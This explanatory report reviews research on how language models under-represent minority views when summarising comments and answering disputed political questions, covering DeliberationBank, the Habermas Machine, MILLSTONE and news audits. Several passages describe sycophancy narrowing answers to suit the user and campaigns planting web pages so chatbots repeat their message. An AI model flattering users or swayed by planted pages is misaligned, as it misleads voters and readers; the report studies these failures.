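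Developers can reduce oversimplification by training models to prefer answers that keep what matters. Ellinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama 3.1 8B on only 116 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was more complete. On words not used in training, the share of complete answers rose by 26 percentage points for explanations in simple language and 14 points for explanations for a five-year-old. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Eikema and colleagues in which fine-tuning improved how well models' hedging matched their uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they didn't test it.

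For important texts, an expert can correct the model's draft. In Im and Färber's project, computer scientists edited 47 of the simplified summaries. They were told to keep necessary technical terms and the original strength of each claim. In one summary, they changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". By a standard readability formula, the edited versions were about one school grade harder to read than the model's.

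## Summaries of what many people said

Councils, companies and researchers often collect more comments than anyone has time to read, and some now ask a language model to summarise them. Researchers can find missing opinions more easily in these summaries than in answers a model gives without a source text, because they can compare the summary with the comments. Agreeing on which omissions are faults is harder, because that depends on what the summary is for.

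### A hundred comments in five sentences

Suppose a council asks residents about closing the high street to cars, and 100 people reply. Eighty support the plan because the street would be safer and quieter. Fifteen shopkeepers oppose it because vans couldn't deliver. Five residents who can't walk far want the council to let disabled drivers through. The council asks a model to summarize the replies in five sentences.

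If each view gets space in proportion to its support, the supporters get four sentences, the shopkeepers three-quarters of a sentence and the disabled residents a quarter. That is enough for a short clause about an exemption, but if the model rounds to whole sentences, it leaves the disabled residents out. If every view gets equal space instead, the views of 5 per cent of the residents fill a third of the summary, and a councillor who doesn't know the numbers may think opinion is evenly divided.

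A model can also merge comments that sound alike. Deliveries and disabled parking both concern getting to the street, so after four sentences about safety and quiet, the model might cover both with "Some residents were worried about access." The 20 people with reservations get one sentence in five, which matches their share, but the council can't tell that one group needs time for deliveries and the other needs an exemption.

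The table compares these summaries. The distance is the total variation distance between each view's share of the space and its share of the comments.

| Summary | Sentences for supporters | For shopkeepers | For disabled residents | Distance | Views a reader can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in proportion to support | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Rounded to whole sentences | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 of 3 |
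| Equal space for every view | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.47 | 3 of 3 |
| Similar comments merged | 4 | 1, shared | 1, shared | 0, with the two smaller groups counted together | 1 of 3 |

Covering every view is a different aim from being fair to people, which means giving each person's opinion the same weight. The rounded summary is almost perfectly fair to people by this measure, even though it leaves out a view. The summary that gives each view equal space includes them all but is the least fair to people, with by far the largest distance.

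A council still deciding whether to close the street needs to know how many people are on each side. Once it has decided and is drafting the rules, the five comments about disabled drivers are more useful than another sentence about quiet. A summary that gave each view one sentence, including the number of people who hold it, would serve both purposes if the model counted correctly.

### How people judged summaries in DeliberationBank

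Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built the DeliberationBank dataset to test summaries of public opinion. They asked ten questions, each to 300 Americans, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives.

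Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own on one of the questions, then judged a summary by four criteria:

- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the judge's own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it gives.
- Neutrality: whether it presents a balanced view of the issue.
- Policy approval: whether the judge would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

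Representativeness is the most relevant criterion for missing views, since a summary can seem informative and neutral to someone who doesn't know what it left out. But a low score doesn't prove that the summary left something out, because the judges hadn't written the comments it was based on. A judge with a view that no commenter held would find it missing from even a perfect summary.

Human judgements are expensive, so many researchers now use language models as judges instead. Zhu and colleagues gave several models the same summaries and instructions as the human judges. The correlation between the models' scores and people's was at most 0.4 on every criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A developer who used such a judge to improve summaries could easily end up with summaries that people don't find more representative.

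The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on most of the human judgements. On the rest, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's, which is better but still only moderate agreement. It took about 0.03 seconds for each judgement, compared with more than eight for most language models. Its ranking of the five summarising models by representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with people's. With only five models, chance alone would produce a match at least that close about one time in six.

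DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overall scores ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from ten to about 100, then levelled off, so a council that gives a model 300 comments instead of 100 may not get a better summary.

### How much worse summaries represent minorities

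To test how well summaries represent minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. Participants counted as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The researchers also applied a second definition to all ten original questions, using software to find opinions whose meaning was unusually far from the others.

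The table shows how much lower the minority's average representativeness score was. The last column converts the gap into points on the five-point scale people used, where one point equals 0.125.

| Who counts as the minority | Questions | Gap | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | AI | about 0.02 | 0.16 |
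| Opinions that software finds unusual | Tariffs and AI | about 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.24 and 0.32 |
| Opinions that software finds unusual | All ten | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Randomly chosen opinions, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Every model had a gap, and it ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 on the ten questions, so switching models would do little for minorities. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap was largest for tariffs because few participants considered themselves a minority on that topic, which made their opinions easier to overlook.

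An average gap of only a third of a rating point can hide a serious loss for a few people. If a summary represented nine-tenths of the minority just as well as it represented everyone else but lowered the remaining tenth's scores by 0.36, the average gap would also be 0.036. The published averages don't show whether the summaries represented many people slightly worse or a few people not at all.

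Both definitions of a minority have weaknesses. People can be wrong about what most Americans think, so someone who feels outnumbered may have written one of the most common comments. The software may label a comment a minority view only because it words a common opinion oddly or wanders off the subject. The two methods agree on the direction of the gap, which is somewhat reassuring.

A more serious concern is that these scores came from DeliberationJudge, not from people. The model was trained on ratings by people, most of whom presumably held common views. It may underestimate how well a summary reflects an unusual opinion simply because its training data contained few like it. The comparison with randomly chosen opinions doesn't rule this out, but asking people with minority views to rate the same summaries would.

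The order of the comments made no consistent difference. The paper's introduction mentions sensitivity to order, but in the detailed test, which used GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model, representativeness did not steadily rise or fall from the first comment to the last. This was true with both 500 and 1,000 comments.

### Separate summaries for left and right

Order mattered much more in an earlier test with fewer, longer texts. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, used 907 issues from The Flip Side, a publication that collects passages by left- and right-leaning American commentators and sums up each side in a sentence. In their dataset, PoliSum, a model receives about ten passages from both sides, mixed together, and has to write one sentence for the left and one for the right. This should stop the larger or louder side from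 crowding out the other.

When summarising one side's views, GPT-4o and the larger Llama models drew mainly on passages that leaned that way, while three weaker models drew about equally on left-leaning and right-leaning passages. Six political science students rated summaries by three of the models. They scored GPT-4o's higher than The Flip Side's own sentences on criteria such as whether a summary showed the side's attitude and how strong that attitude was. However, GPT-4o's sentences were twice as long, so they had more room for detail.

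Deas and McKeown also conclude that all 11 models had trouble staying faithful to the side they were summarising. The evidence for this is weak. Automatic measures scored the models' summaries far lower than sentences copied from the passages, but a copied sentence is bound to agree with its source. One measure also gave 94.4 out of 100 to a summary of the right's view of the Attorney General's testimony and 0.8 to the matching summary of the left's view, although neither contained a noticeable error.

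The analysis of which passages the models used is more convincing. All the models took the most from the first passage and tended to take less from each later one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this least, but still more than the human editors. Models also tended to rely on a few passages instead of combining them all. For example, The Flip Side summarized the right as applauding Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court. Three models wrote instead that Republicans had broken no norms, a point made in only some of the passages. Dividing opinion into left and right thus keeps either side from crowding out the other, but doesn't protect smaller views within a side.

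*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024) tested how models summarize reviews and medical trials. Even the best models, including GPT-4, wrote summaries that depended too much on the order of the texts and too little on their content, such as the ratio of positive to negative reviews.

These results and those from DeliberationBank may all be correct. A one-sentence summary of ten long passages has room for only one or two of them. Among 1,000 short comments, many repeat one another, so if a model skips a late comment, an earlier one probably made the same point. The newer models may also be less sensitive to order. Anyone who summarises a few long texts, or lets an assistant answer from a few retrieved web pages, can check whether order matters by changing it and running the request again.

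### Arguments that few people make

Polis, an older online platform for public discussion, avoids some of these problems by counting votes. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's. Software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that different groups accept. The votes show how many people support each statement, so nobody has to estimate support from prose, but a moderator still has to write the report.

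In 2023, Small and colleagues tried using language models to summarize what many people said. According to Zhu and colleagues, the trial showed that models could help moderators, but that a long discussion might be too much text for a model to read at once. They also cite Small and colleagues' warning that models may give the majority too much weight. Length is less of an obstacle now, since the models in DeliberationBank read 1,000 comments at a time, but the minority gap suggests that the warning about majorities still applies.

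Votes don't help when people have only written comments. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) examines a method for this case, key point analysis. A system lists the main arguments, then matches each comment to one of them to count how many people made each argument. The researchers tested ChatGPT and two specialised systems on two collections of online debates and a public consultation about COVID-19 policy.

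They then repeated the matching test with only the arguments that the fewest people had made. ChatGPT did worse on these in all three collections. One specialised system hardly got worse on one of the debate collections, so it is possible to handle rare arguments. ChatGPT was also poor at matching in general. It scored between 0.17 and 0.46 out of 1, while the best specialised system for each collection scored between 0.61 and 0.82. A model that matches this poorly could write a good list of arguments and still be badly wrong about how many people had made each one.

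When ChatGPT saw only the policy proposal, its key points for the consultation were closer to those written by people than when it read the comments. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to style, because the model copied the commenters' informal language. Even so, a model can write a plausible summary of a consultation without reading any of the comments, so plausibility is poor evidence that a summary represents what people said.

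The ChatGPT of 2023 was much weaker than current models, but another finding doesn't depend on the model. In the consultation, 64 per cent of the noun phrases in the rarer arguments never appeared in the common ones. The figure was 40 per cent in one debate collection and 17 per cent in the other, whose creators had already removed rare arguments. Rare arguments often concern something that nobody else has mentioned, like the disabled drivers in the high street example, and a reader can't work them out from the majority's comments.

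### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to write a statement that all members of a group can accept, even if they started with different opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), its developers report experiments with 5,734 participants. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), these took place in Britain in April and May 2023, and the system used an older model called Chinchilla.

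*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI mediation works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. People write criticisms, and the system drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' high approval.

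Whether a minority's wishes survive this election depends largely on how many people in the majority prefer a draft without them. Suppose one draft simply closes the high street, and another closes it but allows disabled drivers and early deliveries. If all 80 supporters of the closure prefer the first draft even slightly, it wins by 80 votes to 20, however strongly the others object, because a ranking records which draft each person prefers but not by how much. If half of the supporters prefer the second draft, it wins by 60 to 40.

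An earlier version of the system used the strength of people's preferences, and its developers could set it to consider only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues explain that such a system may be easier to manipulate, because people can exaggerate how much they dislike an option. They point out that developers could also change how the election counts votes to give minorities more influence.

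In the experiments, the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. The statements revised after criticism gave minority views more than their proportional weight, plausibly because people who agree with a statement have little to criticise, so most of the detailed suggestions come from those who disagree. The machine's statements did not differ significantly from human mediators' in whether they included the minority's position, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

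The Habermas Machine is good evidence that a model doesn't have to favour the majority when developers design the whole procedure around the participants. It is weaker evidence about a minority of 5 per cent, because the groups were so small that even one dissenter was a substantial share. Everyone could also object before the final version, which a resident whose comment is left out of an ordinary summary usually can't do.

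People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators just over 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which also reviews the objections. Volpe argues that seeking consensus can conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal for organising a discussion. Palomo Hernández objects that the training data, the target and the method of counting votes all build in a particular view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also argue that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, stresses the relationships people form when they talk to one another.

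Volpe's objection is the most relevant to oversimplification. A statement everyone can sign may succeed because it leaves out what they disagree about. That is acceptable if readers know the statement describes common ground, but it would mislead a minister who took it for an account of everything the participants thought.

One way to avoid this is to choose several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues on sets of statements that are mathematically guaranteed to represent people's opinions in proportion. Small groups may still not get their own statement. With five statements for 100 residents, each statement represents 20 people, so the shopkeepers and the disabled residents would have to share one.

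A short text by a model can also cover more views than the text people would otherwise read. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used models to simulate Swiss members of parliament discussing 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. The resulting statements were at most 200 tokens long and generally covered more of the views within a party than the party's own press release did, though the advantage varied between parties. The comparison favors the statements because a press release is supposed to present a united front. The lawmakers were also simulated, and simulated people tend to disagree less than real ones.

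### Asking a model to count before it writes

People often reason better about "10 out of 100" than about an abstract probability. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested whether the same wording helps models. They prompted the model to work out how many comments were, say, positive or negative, and then to write a summary that reflected those numbers. Anyone can try this because it needs no access to the model's settings.

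They used 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly divided between two sides, and the rest were split 75 to 25 one way or the other. The table shows the share of summaries that an automatic measure classed as unfair when the model worked step by step, with and without counting first.

| Model | Reviews | Reviews, counting first | Tweets | Tweets, counting first |
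|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% | 56.7% | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.2% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 66.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that counting makes summaries fairer, especially in larger models. The gains on this measure are small and uneven, though some of their other measures improved more clearly. When the prompt was a plain request without step-by-step reasoning, counting first made the review summaries slightly less fair in four of the five models. The small Llama model sometimes ignored the instruction to count.

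Two-thirds of the tweet summaries were unfair for nearly every model and prompt, and two-thirds of the sets of tweets had a 75/25 split. This would happen if the models wrote much the same mix of opinions whatever the tweets contained, because one mix can match only one of the three kinds of set. The averages can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that summaries change too little with the ratio of positive to negative reviews.

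Giving the model the correct numbers produced the fairest summaries, so the models' own counting seems to be part of the problem. Software that labels and counts the comments first should help more than telling the model to count. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) similarly proposes combining people's beliefs explicitly, instead of letting the model determine how much influence a minority should have. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* recommends generating a varied set of summaries and keeping the one that best matches the overall balance of the sources, or none if all of them are poor.

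A summary can count both sides correctly and still leave out distinct views within one side. For example, a model's summary could correctly state that 80 residents support closing the high street and 20 have reservations, but omit that some of the 20 are worried about deliveries and others about disabled parking.

### Choosing comments before summarising

A developer can also control which comments the model reads. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) used software to label comments by sentiment, emotion and topic. They then selected a small sample with the same proportion of each label as the whole collection (stratified sampling) and had GPT-5 summarise it. They tested this on Amazon reviews, Tripadvisor reviews and posts on X about the 2024 American election.

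With samples of 20 comments, the selected comments preserved the topics of the full collection better than random ones did (a score of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.57). Their summaries were also closer in meaning to a summary of the full collection (a similarity of 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.77). The model read about 97.5 per cent less text. Topic preservation improved most for the election posts, where a random sample was most likely to miss something.

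For the high street, a proportional sample of 20 would contain 16 supporters, three shopkeepers and one disabled resident. A random sample of 20 would leave out all five disabled residents about 32 per cent of the time, so stratified sampling would be an improvement. But it works only if the software treats disabled access as a separate topic. If the software sorts comments only into positive and negative, the four negative places could all go to shopkeepers. The method is also more likely to select comments that contain many of the collection's most typical words, which makes it less likely to include an unusual point.

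With very small samples, the method can exclude a small group entirely. Its simplest version multiplies each group's share by the sample size and rounds the result. For a sample of five, the disabled residents' quota is 0.25, which rounds to zero, so the software rejects all their comments. A random sample of five would include at least one of their comments about 23 per cent of the time.

The experiments don't show whether the method helps minority viewpoints, because Marozzo and Iannicelli compared the results with topics and summaries that a model had produced from the full collection. If the full summary left out a rare view, a sample that also left it out would do no worse in the comparison. They mention giving priority to minority viewpoints as future work.

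A council that wants coverage could instead give the model several comments from every group, however small, along with the number of people in each group, so that it doesn't present five people as a third of the town. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models use correct numbers when given them. Someone should still read the comments that fit none of the groups, since the software may have no label for a new concern.

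## Answers on disputed political and factual questions

A council that gives a model its residents' comments chooses what the model reads, but software makes that choice when somebody asks a chatbot with web search about a disputed policy. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users said they used them to search for information. Search usually makes a model's claims more varied, but a common view can still become more prominent at every stage between the question and the answer.

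### Which pages the software fetches

Suppose someone asks whether fires benefit forests. This question is from ConflictingQA, a dataset of debatable web searches used in *MODS* (2025), a paper on summarising documents that disagree. The model first turns the question into a search query. If it searches for "benefits of forest fires", most of the results will list benefits, so the query can determine much of the answer before the model reads anything.

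The search engine then ranks the pages, and the model reads perhaps the first ten. For example, seven might answer yes and three no. Five of the seven copy one press release from a forestry agency, while the remaining five pages, two yes and three no, each report a separate study. Each side therefore has three independent sources, but a model that counts pages counts the agency five times and finds a seven-to-three majority for yes. The mistake is easy to make because a website that rewrites a press release often doesn't mention where the text came from.

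Removing the copies still wouldn't settle whether fire helps forests. Frequent, mild fires help some pine forests by clearing the undergrowth, but severe fires can kill even mature trees. The studies may therefore all be right about the fires and forests they examined. Answering "yes" or "experts disagree" leaves out that the effect depends on the type of fire and forest.

Researchers can test the search stage on its own. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) introduced a benchmark that checks whether the retrieved passages cover several perspectives on a question. Its questions come from a debate website and opinion surveys. For each survey question, GPT-4 wrote one supporting and one opposing perspective, so a search can pass with one passage for each side and still miss a third position, such as that the answer depends on the circumstances.

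People who want chatbots to give a particular answer can publish web pages that support it. Some companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first, hoping chatbots will repeat the ranking. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* reports that political campaigns in the United States have begun to do something similar. According to NOTUS, a news outlet in Washington, two senior analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool that records what Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT write about candidates in each state, and which sources they use. A campaign can use that information to decide where to place its message. Its view could then become common among the pages a chatbot reads even if no more people hold it.

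A chatbot's answer may also depend on where a question is asked and in what language. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large audit of chatbots' news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In one example, the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT answered yes, mainly against Canada and Mexico. A Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, and Perplexity named the European Union as the main target. The two broadcasters used different assistants and told each one to prefer their own reporting, so the example can't isolate the effect of language. It does show how two people can ask the same question and each get a confident answer that reflects local coverage.

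A model can also mistake a lack of coverage for a denial. When the Georgian public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

### How supplied arguments move a model's answer

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) left out the search stage and supplied the arguments themselves so that they could vary how many supported each side. They took 107 disputes and about a thousand human-written arguments for and against from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Five models answered questions about all 107 disputes. Four more, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, answered only the ten questions on which the first five disagreed most.

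Triedman and Shmatikov made the models choose one of two positions. They gave the models no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. They used six neutral wordings of each question, ran each one 15 times and shuffled the arguments. The table shows Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers when asked whether historic statues should come down.

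| Arguments supplied | Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers |
|---|---|
| None | Evenly divided |
| Only for removal | 100% for removal |
| Three for removal, one against | 93.3% for removal |
| One for removal, three against | 59.4% against removal |
| Only against removal | 97.2% against removal |

If Haiku's answers had matched the proportion of arguments on each side, both three-to-one cases would have produced a 75 per cent majority. The majority was 18 points larger than that in one case and 16 points smaller in the other. Both the number of arguments and the side they supported clearly affected Haiku's answers.

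A single argument can even outweigh three opposing ones. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law in only 6.7 per cent of answers, although most of the arguments were still against it. One argument may have been enough because the model already tended to favour the law. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted the answers by more than 50 per cent on at least one issue.

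For search, this suggests that giving the model one good page from the less common side may matter more than matching the proportions of views across the whole web. It also means one planted page could do a lot of damage. Asking a second assistant offers limited protection, because an argument that swayed one model tended to sway others. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the main exception.

Triedman and Shmatikov supplied different arguments rather than repeated ones, so their experiment doesn't show what five copies of a press release would do. They also didn't vary how reliable the sources were. They cite earlier work on what gives a page influence. Wan and colleagues (2024) found that relevance to the question mattered most, although Triedman and Shmatikov object that the wording of that study's questions may have biased the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found that adding statistics and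 quotations made a page more prominent in AI search. A page that answers the question directly and includes a few numbers may therefore have more influence than a more careful one.

When given no arguments, the models took the same side at least 95 per cent of the time in 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue. On 21 issues, nearly every answer from all five fully tested models was on the same side. For example, every model said every time that golf is a sport and that AI is good for society. Triedman and Shmatikov didn't compare the answers with opinion polls, so it is unclear whether these answers match majority opinion.

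The models' "open-mindedness" scores, between 5 and 11 on a scale of 0 to 100, are easy to misread as a sign of stubbornness. To score 100, a model would have to abandon its original view even when every supplied argument supported it. A model that started with a firm opinion, always sided with the more numerous arguments and kept its opinion when the numbers were equal would score only 33. Triedman and Shmatikov stress that no particular score is the right one, because a model that changes its mind for a good argument also changes it for a manipulative one.

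### Recognising what kind of conflict the pages contain

Pages can conflict for different reasons, and each calls for a different answer. If an old page gives last year's price and a new one gives today's, the model should use the new one. If two pages express different opinions about a law, it should report both. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) tested whether models respond appropriately to each type of conflict. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash did so with an ordinary prompt, with a procedure that identified the type of conflict before answering, and with the correct type supplied by the researchers.

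| What the pages contain | Ordinary prompt | Identifying the type first | Told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Different answers that are compatible | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model handled conflicting opinions properly only about a third of the time. That rate doubled when it identified the conflict first, so the model could write the right kind of answer but often didn't recognize when it was needed. The extra step also lowered its score by almost four points where the pages agreed. Some of those new errors may have been the opposite mistake, finding disputes that weren't there.

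A simpler option is for the user to change the prompt. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, compares a plain request for a report with one that asks the model to hedge and to acknowledge different viewpoints "if they exist". That condition is worth keeping, because a model required to give several viewpoints on a settled question, such as whether the Earth is round, may present a dispute where there is none.

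Developers can also separate reading from writing. *MODS* treats each document as a speaker in a moderated discussion and collects the perspectives in an outline, arranged by topic, before it writes a summary. For the question about forests, one topic might be the severity of the fire. The model would then write from an outline that included the condition, even if only two pages mentioned it.

### How many views reach the reader

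Training a base model to be an assistant may help at the writing stage. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reexamined earlier reports that this training makes answers less varied. It attributes much of the apparent loss of variety to the removal of irrelevant text and to longer answers that combine what the base model would have spread over several. Users may then all get the same answer, but with more than one view in it.

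*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether those combined answers include enough of the views people hold. The researchers surveyed 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as free speech, religion and family. They then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 by how well each represented their own perspective, and voted on statements other participants wrote. Software grouped people who voted alike. The researchers counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

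The votes on gun control revealed six views. About 61 per cent of participants supported stricter laws, and about 5 per cent held a mixed position. An answer that covered only these two views would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by its support, the same answer would score 0.66. The table shows the overall results on both scales, where 1 means that an answer covers every view.

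| Answers scored | Every view counts equally | Views count by support |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An imaginary answer that covers one view | 0.17 | 0.52, if it is the largest |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models covered more than twice as many views as a one-sided answer would, but each still missed most views. All eight models' answers combined left out nearly a third of the views. More surprisingly, seven of the eight models did worse in the second column than an answer that satisfied only the largest group, so they often failed to represent even the majority. On a question about carbon emissions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the majority's support for regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick covered only a minority view that stressed the economy.

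The comparison between majorities and minorities is less certain than it looks. About 60 people answered each question, so a group holding a 5 per cent view has only three members, and one generous rating can lift its average above 4. The average of 37 people (61 per cent) rarely moves that much. If most ratings are a little below 4, small groups will average above 4 by luck more often than large ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also point out that people in a large group may share a view and still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

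The score measures coverage alone, so it doesn't fall when a model adds a position that nobody holds. As Wu and Bodhwani argue, the list of views also depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible. A list drawn from Americans may be the wrong standard for a question about Indian farming policy. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the list differ between groups.

Models can also give narrower answers when users reveal their own beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's comments into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell systematically when the question included the user's belief, an effect of sycophancy, which is models' tendency to agree with the user. "Do fires benefit forests?" is therefore a better question than "Fires are good for forests, aren't they?"

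Training can help models cover more perspectives. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained to present several perspectives did so better than larger models that were only instructed to, and in shorter answers. But this kind of training would also need to include settled questions, or a model might learn to present several sides of those as well.

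### Audits of news and election answers

In the EBU's audit, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. In 6 per cent of answers, the assistant seriously confused opinion with fact.

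The full title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives 45 per cent as the rate of misrepresentation. That figure is too broad because it includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or useless link. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's work, 15 per cent misrepresented it through serious inaccuracies. Gemini also raised the average a great deal, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with about 34 per cent for the other three assistants combined.

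The missing context is more relevant to oversimplification. When the Czech public broadcaster asked Copilot what China exports, Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two people with opposing views, but gave only one side. Copilot had problems with context in 23 per cent of its answers, compared with about 10 per cent for each of the other assistants. A Swedish broadcaster blamed the shortness of Copilot's answers.

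Answers to questions that required judgment were also worse than answers to simple ones. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 40 per cent of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The audit has limits as evidence about ordinary use. Every question included a request to prefer a particular broadcaster, which ordinary users rarely make, and the journalists were judging how the assistants had treated their own employers' work. The assistants have also changed since. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent in the audit.

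A more recent audit reported worse results for elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed only on bias or sources, where the result depends more on the evaluators' standards. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave faulty answers with misleading confidence. Shortly before the same midterms, McQue found chatbots giving wrong facts about voting and even recommending candidates.

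Chatbots did better against foreign propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the models had probably learned little about them in training. The chatbots handled them surprisingly well, though some search engines' AI summaries deserved more caution. Propagandists publish in large volumes, and one pro-Kremlin site had increased its output with AI, so the result is good evidence that chatbots don't repeat a false claim just because many pages do.

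### Live disputes and settled questions

A model can present a disputed question as settled, or the reverse. The EBU's audit contains several examples of the first error. When asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. Perplexity told the Czech broadcaster that the law prohibited surrogacy, but Czech law neither permits nor forbids it.

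The second error is false balance, or giving a baseless viewpoint too much space, and the audits are less likely to catch it. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide that sorts the faults into types, has a category for leaving out an important viewpoint but none for false balance, though it recommends that assistants convey how certain a claim is. A developer who used only the list of faults to improve an assistant could reduce the first error without noticing an increase in the second.

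Many questions contain both a settled part and an open part, as the table shows.

| Subject | Settled by evidence | Still open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Human emissions are warming the planet | How quickly to cut emissions, and who should pay |
| Measles vaccination | The vaccine does not cause autism | Whether schools or employers should require it |

Following the experts is a strength on the settled part of a question. Researchers in several countries have compared very large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism rates. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs that result, and an answer that gave equal space to "both sides" would misinform them even if it quoted each side correctly. The model should give the same answer every time, as it should when asked what causes the seasons.

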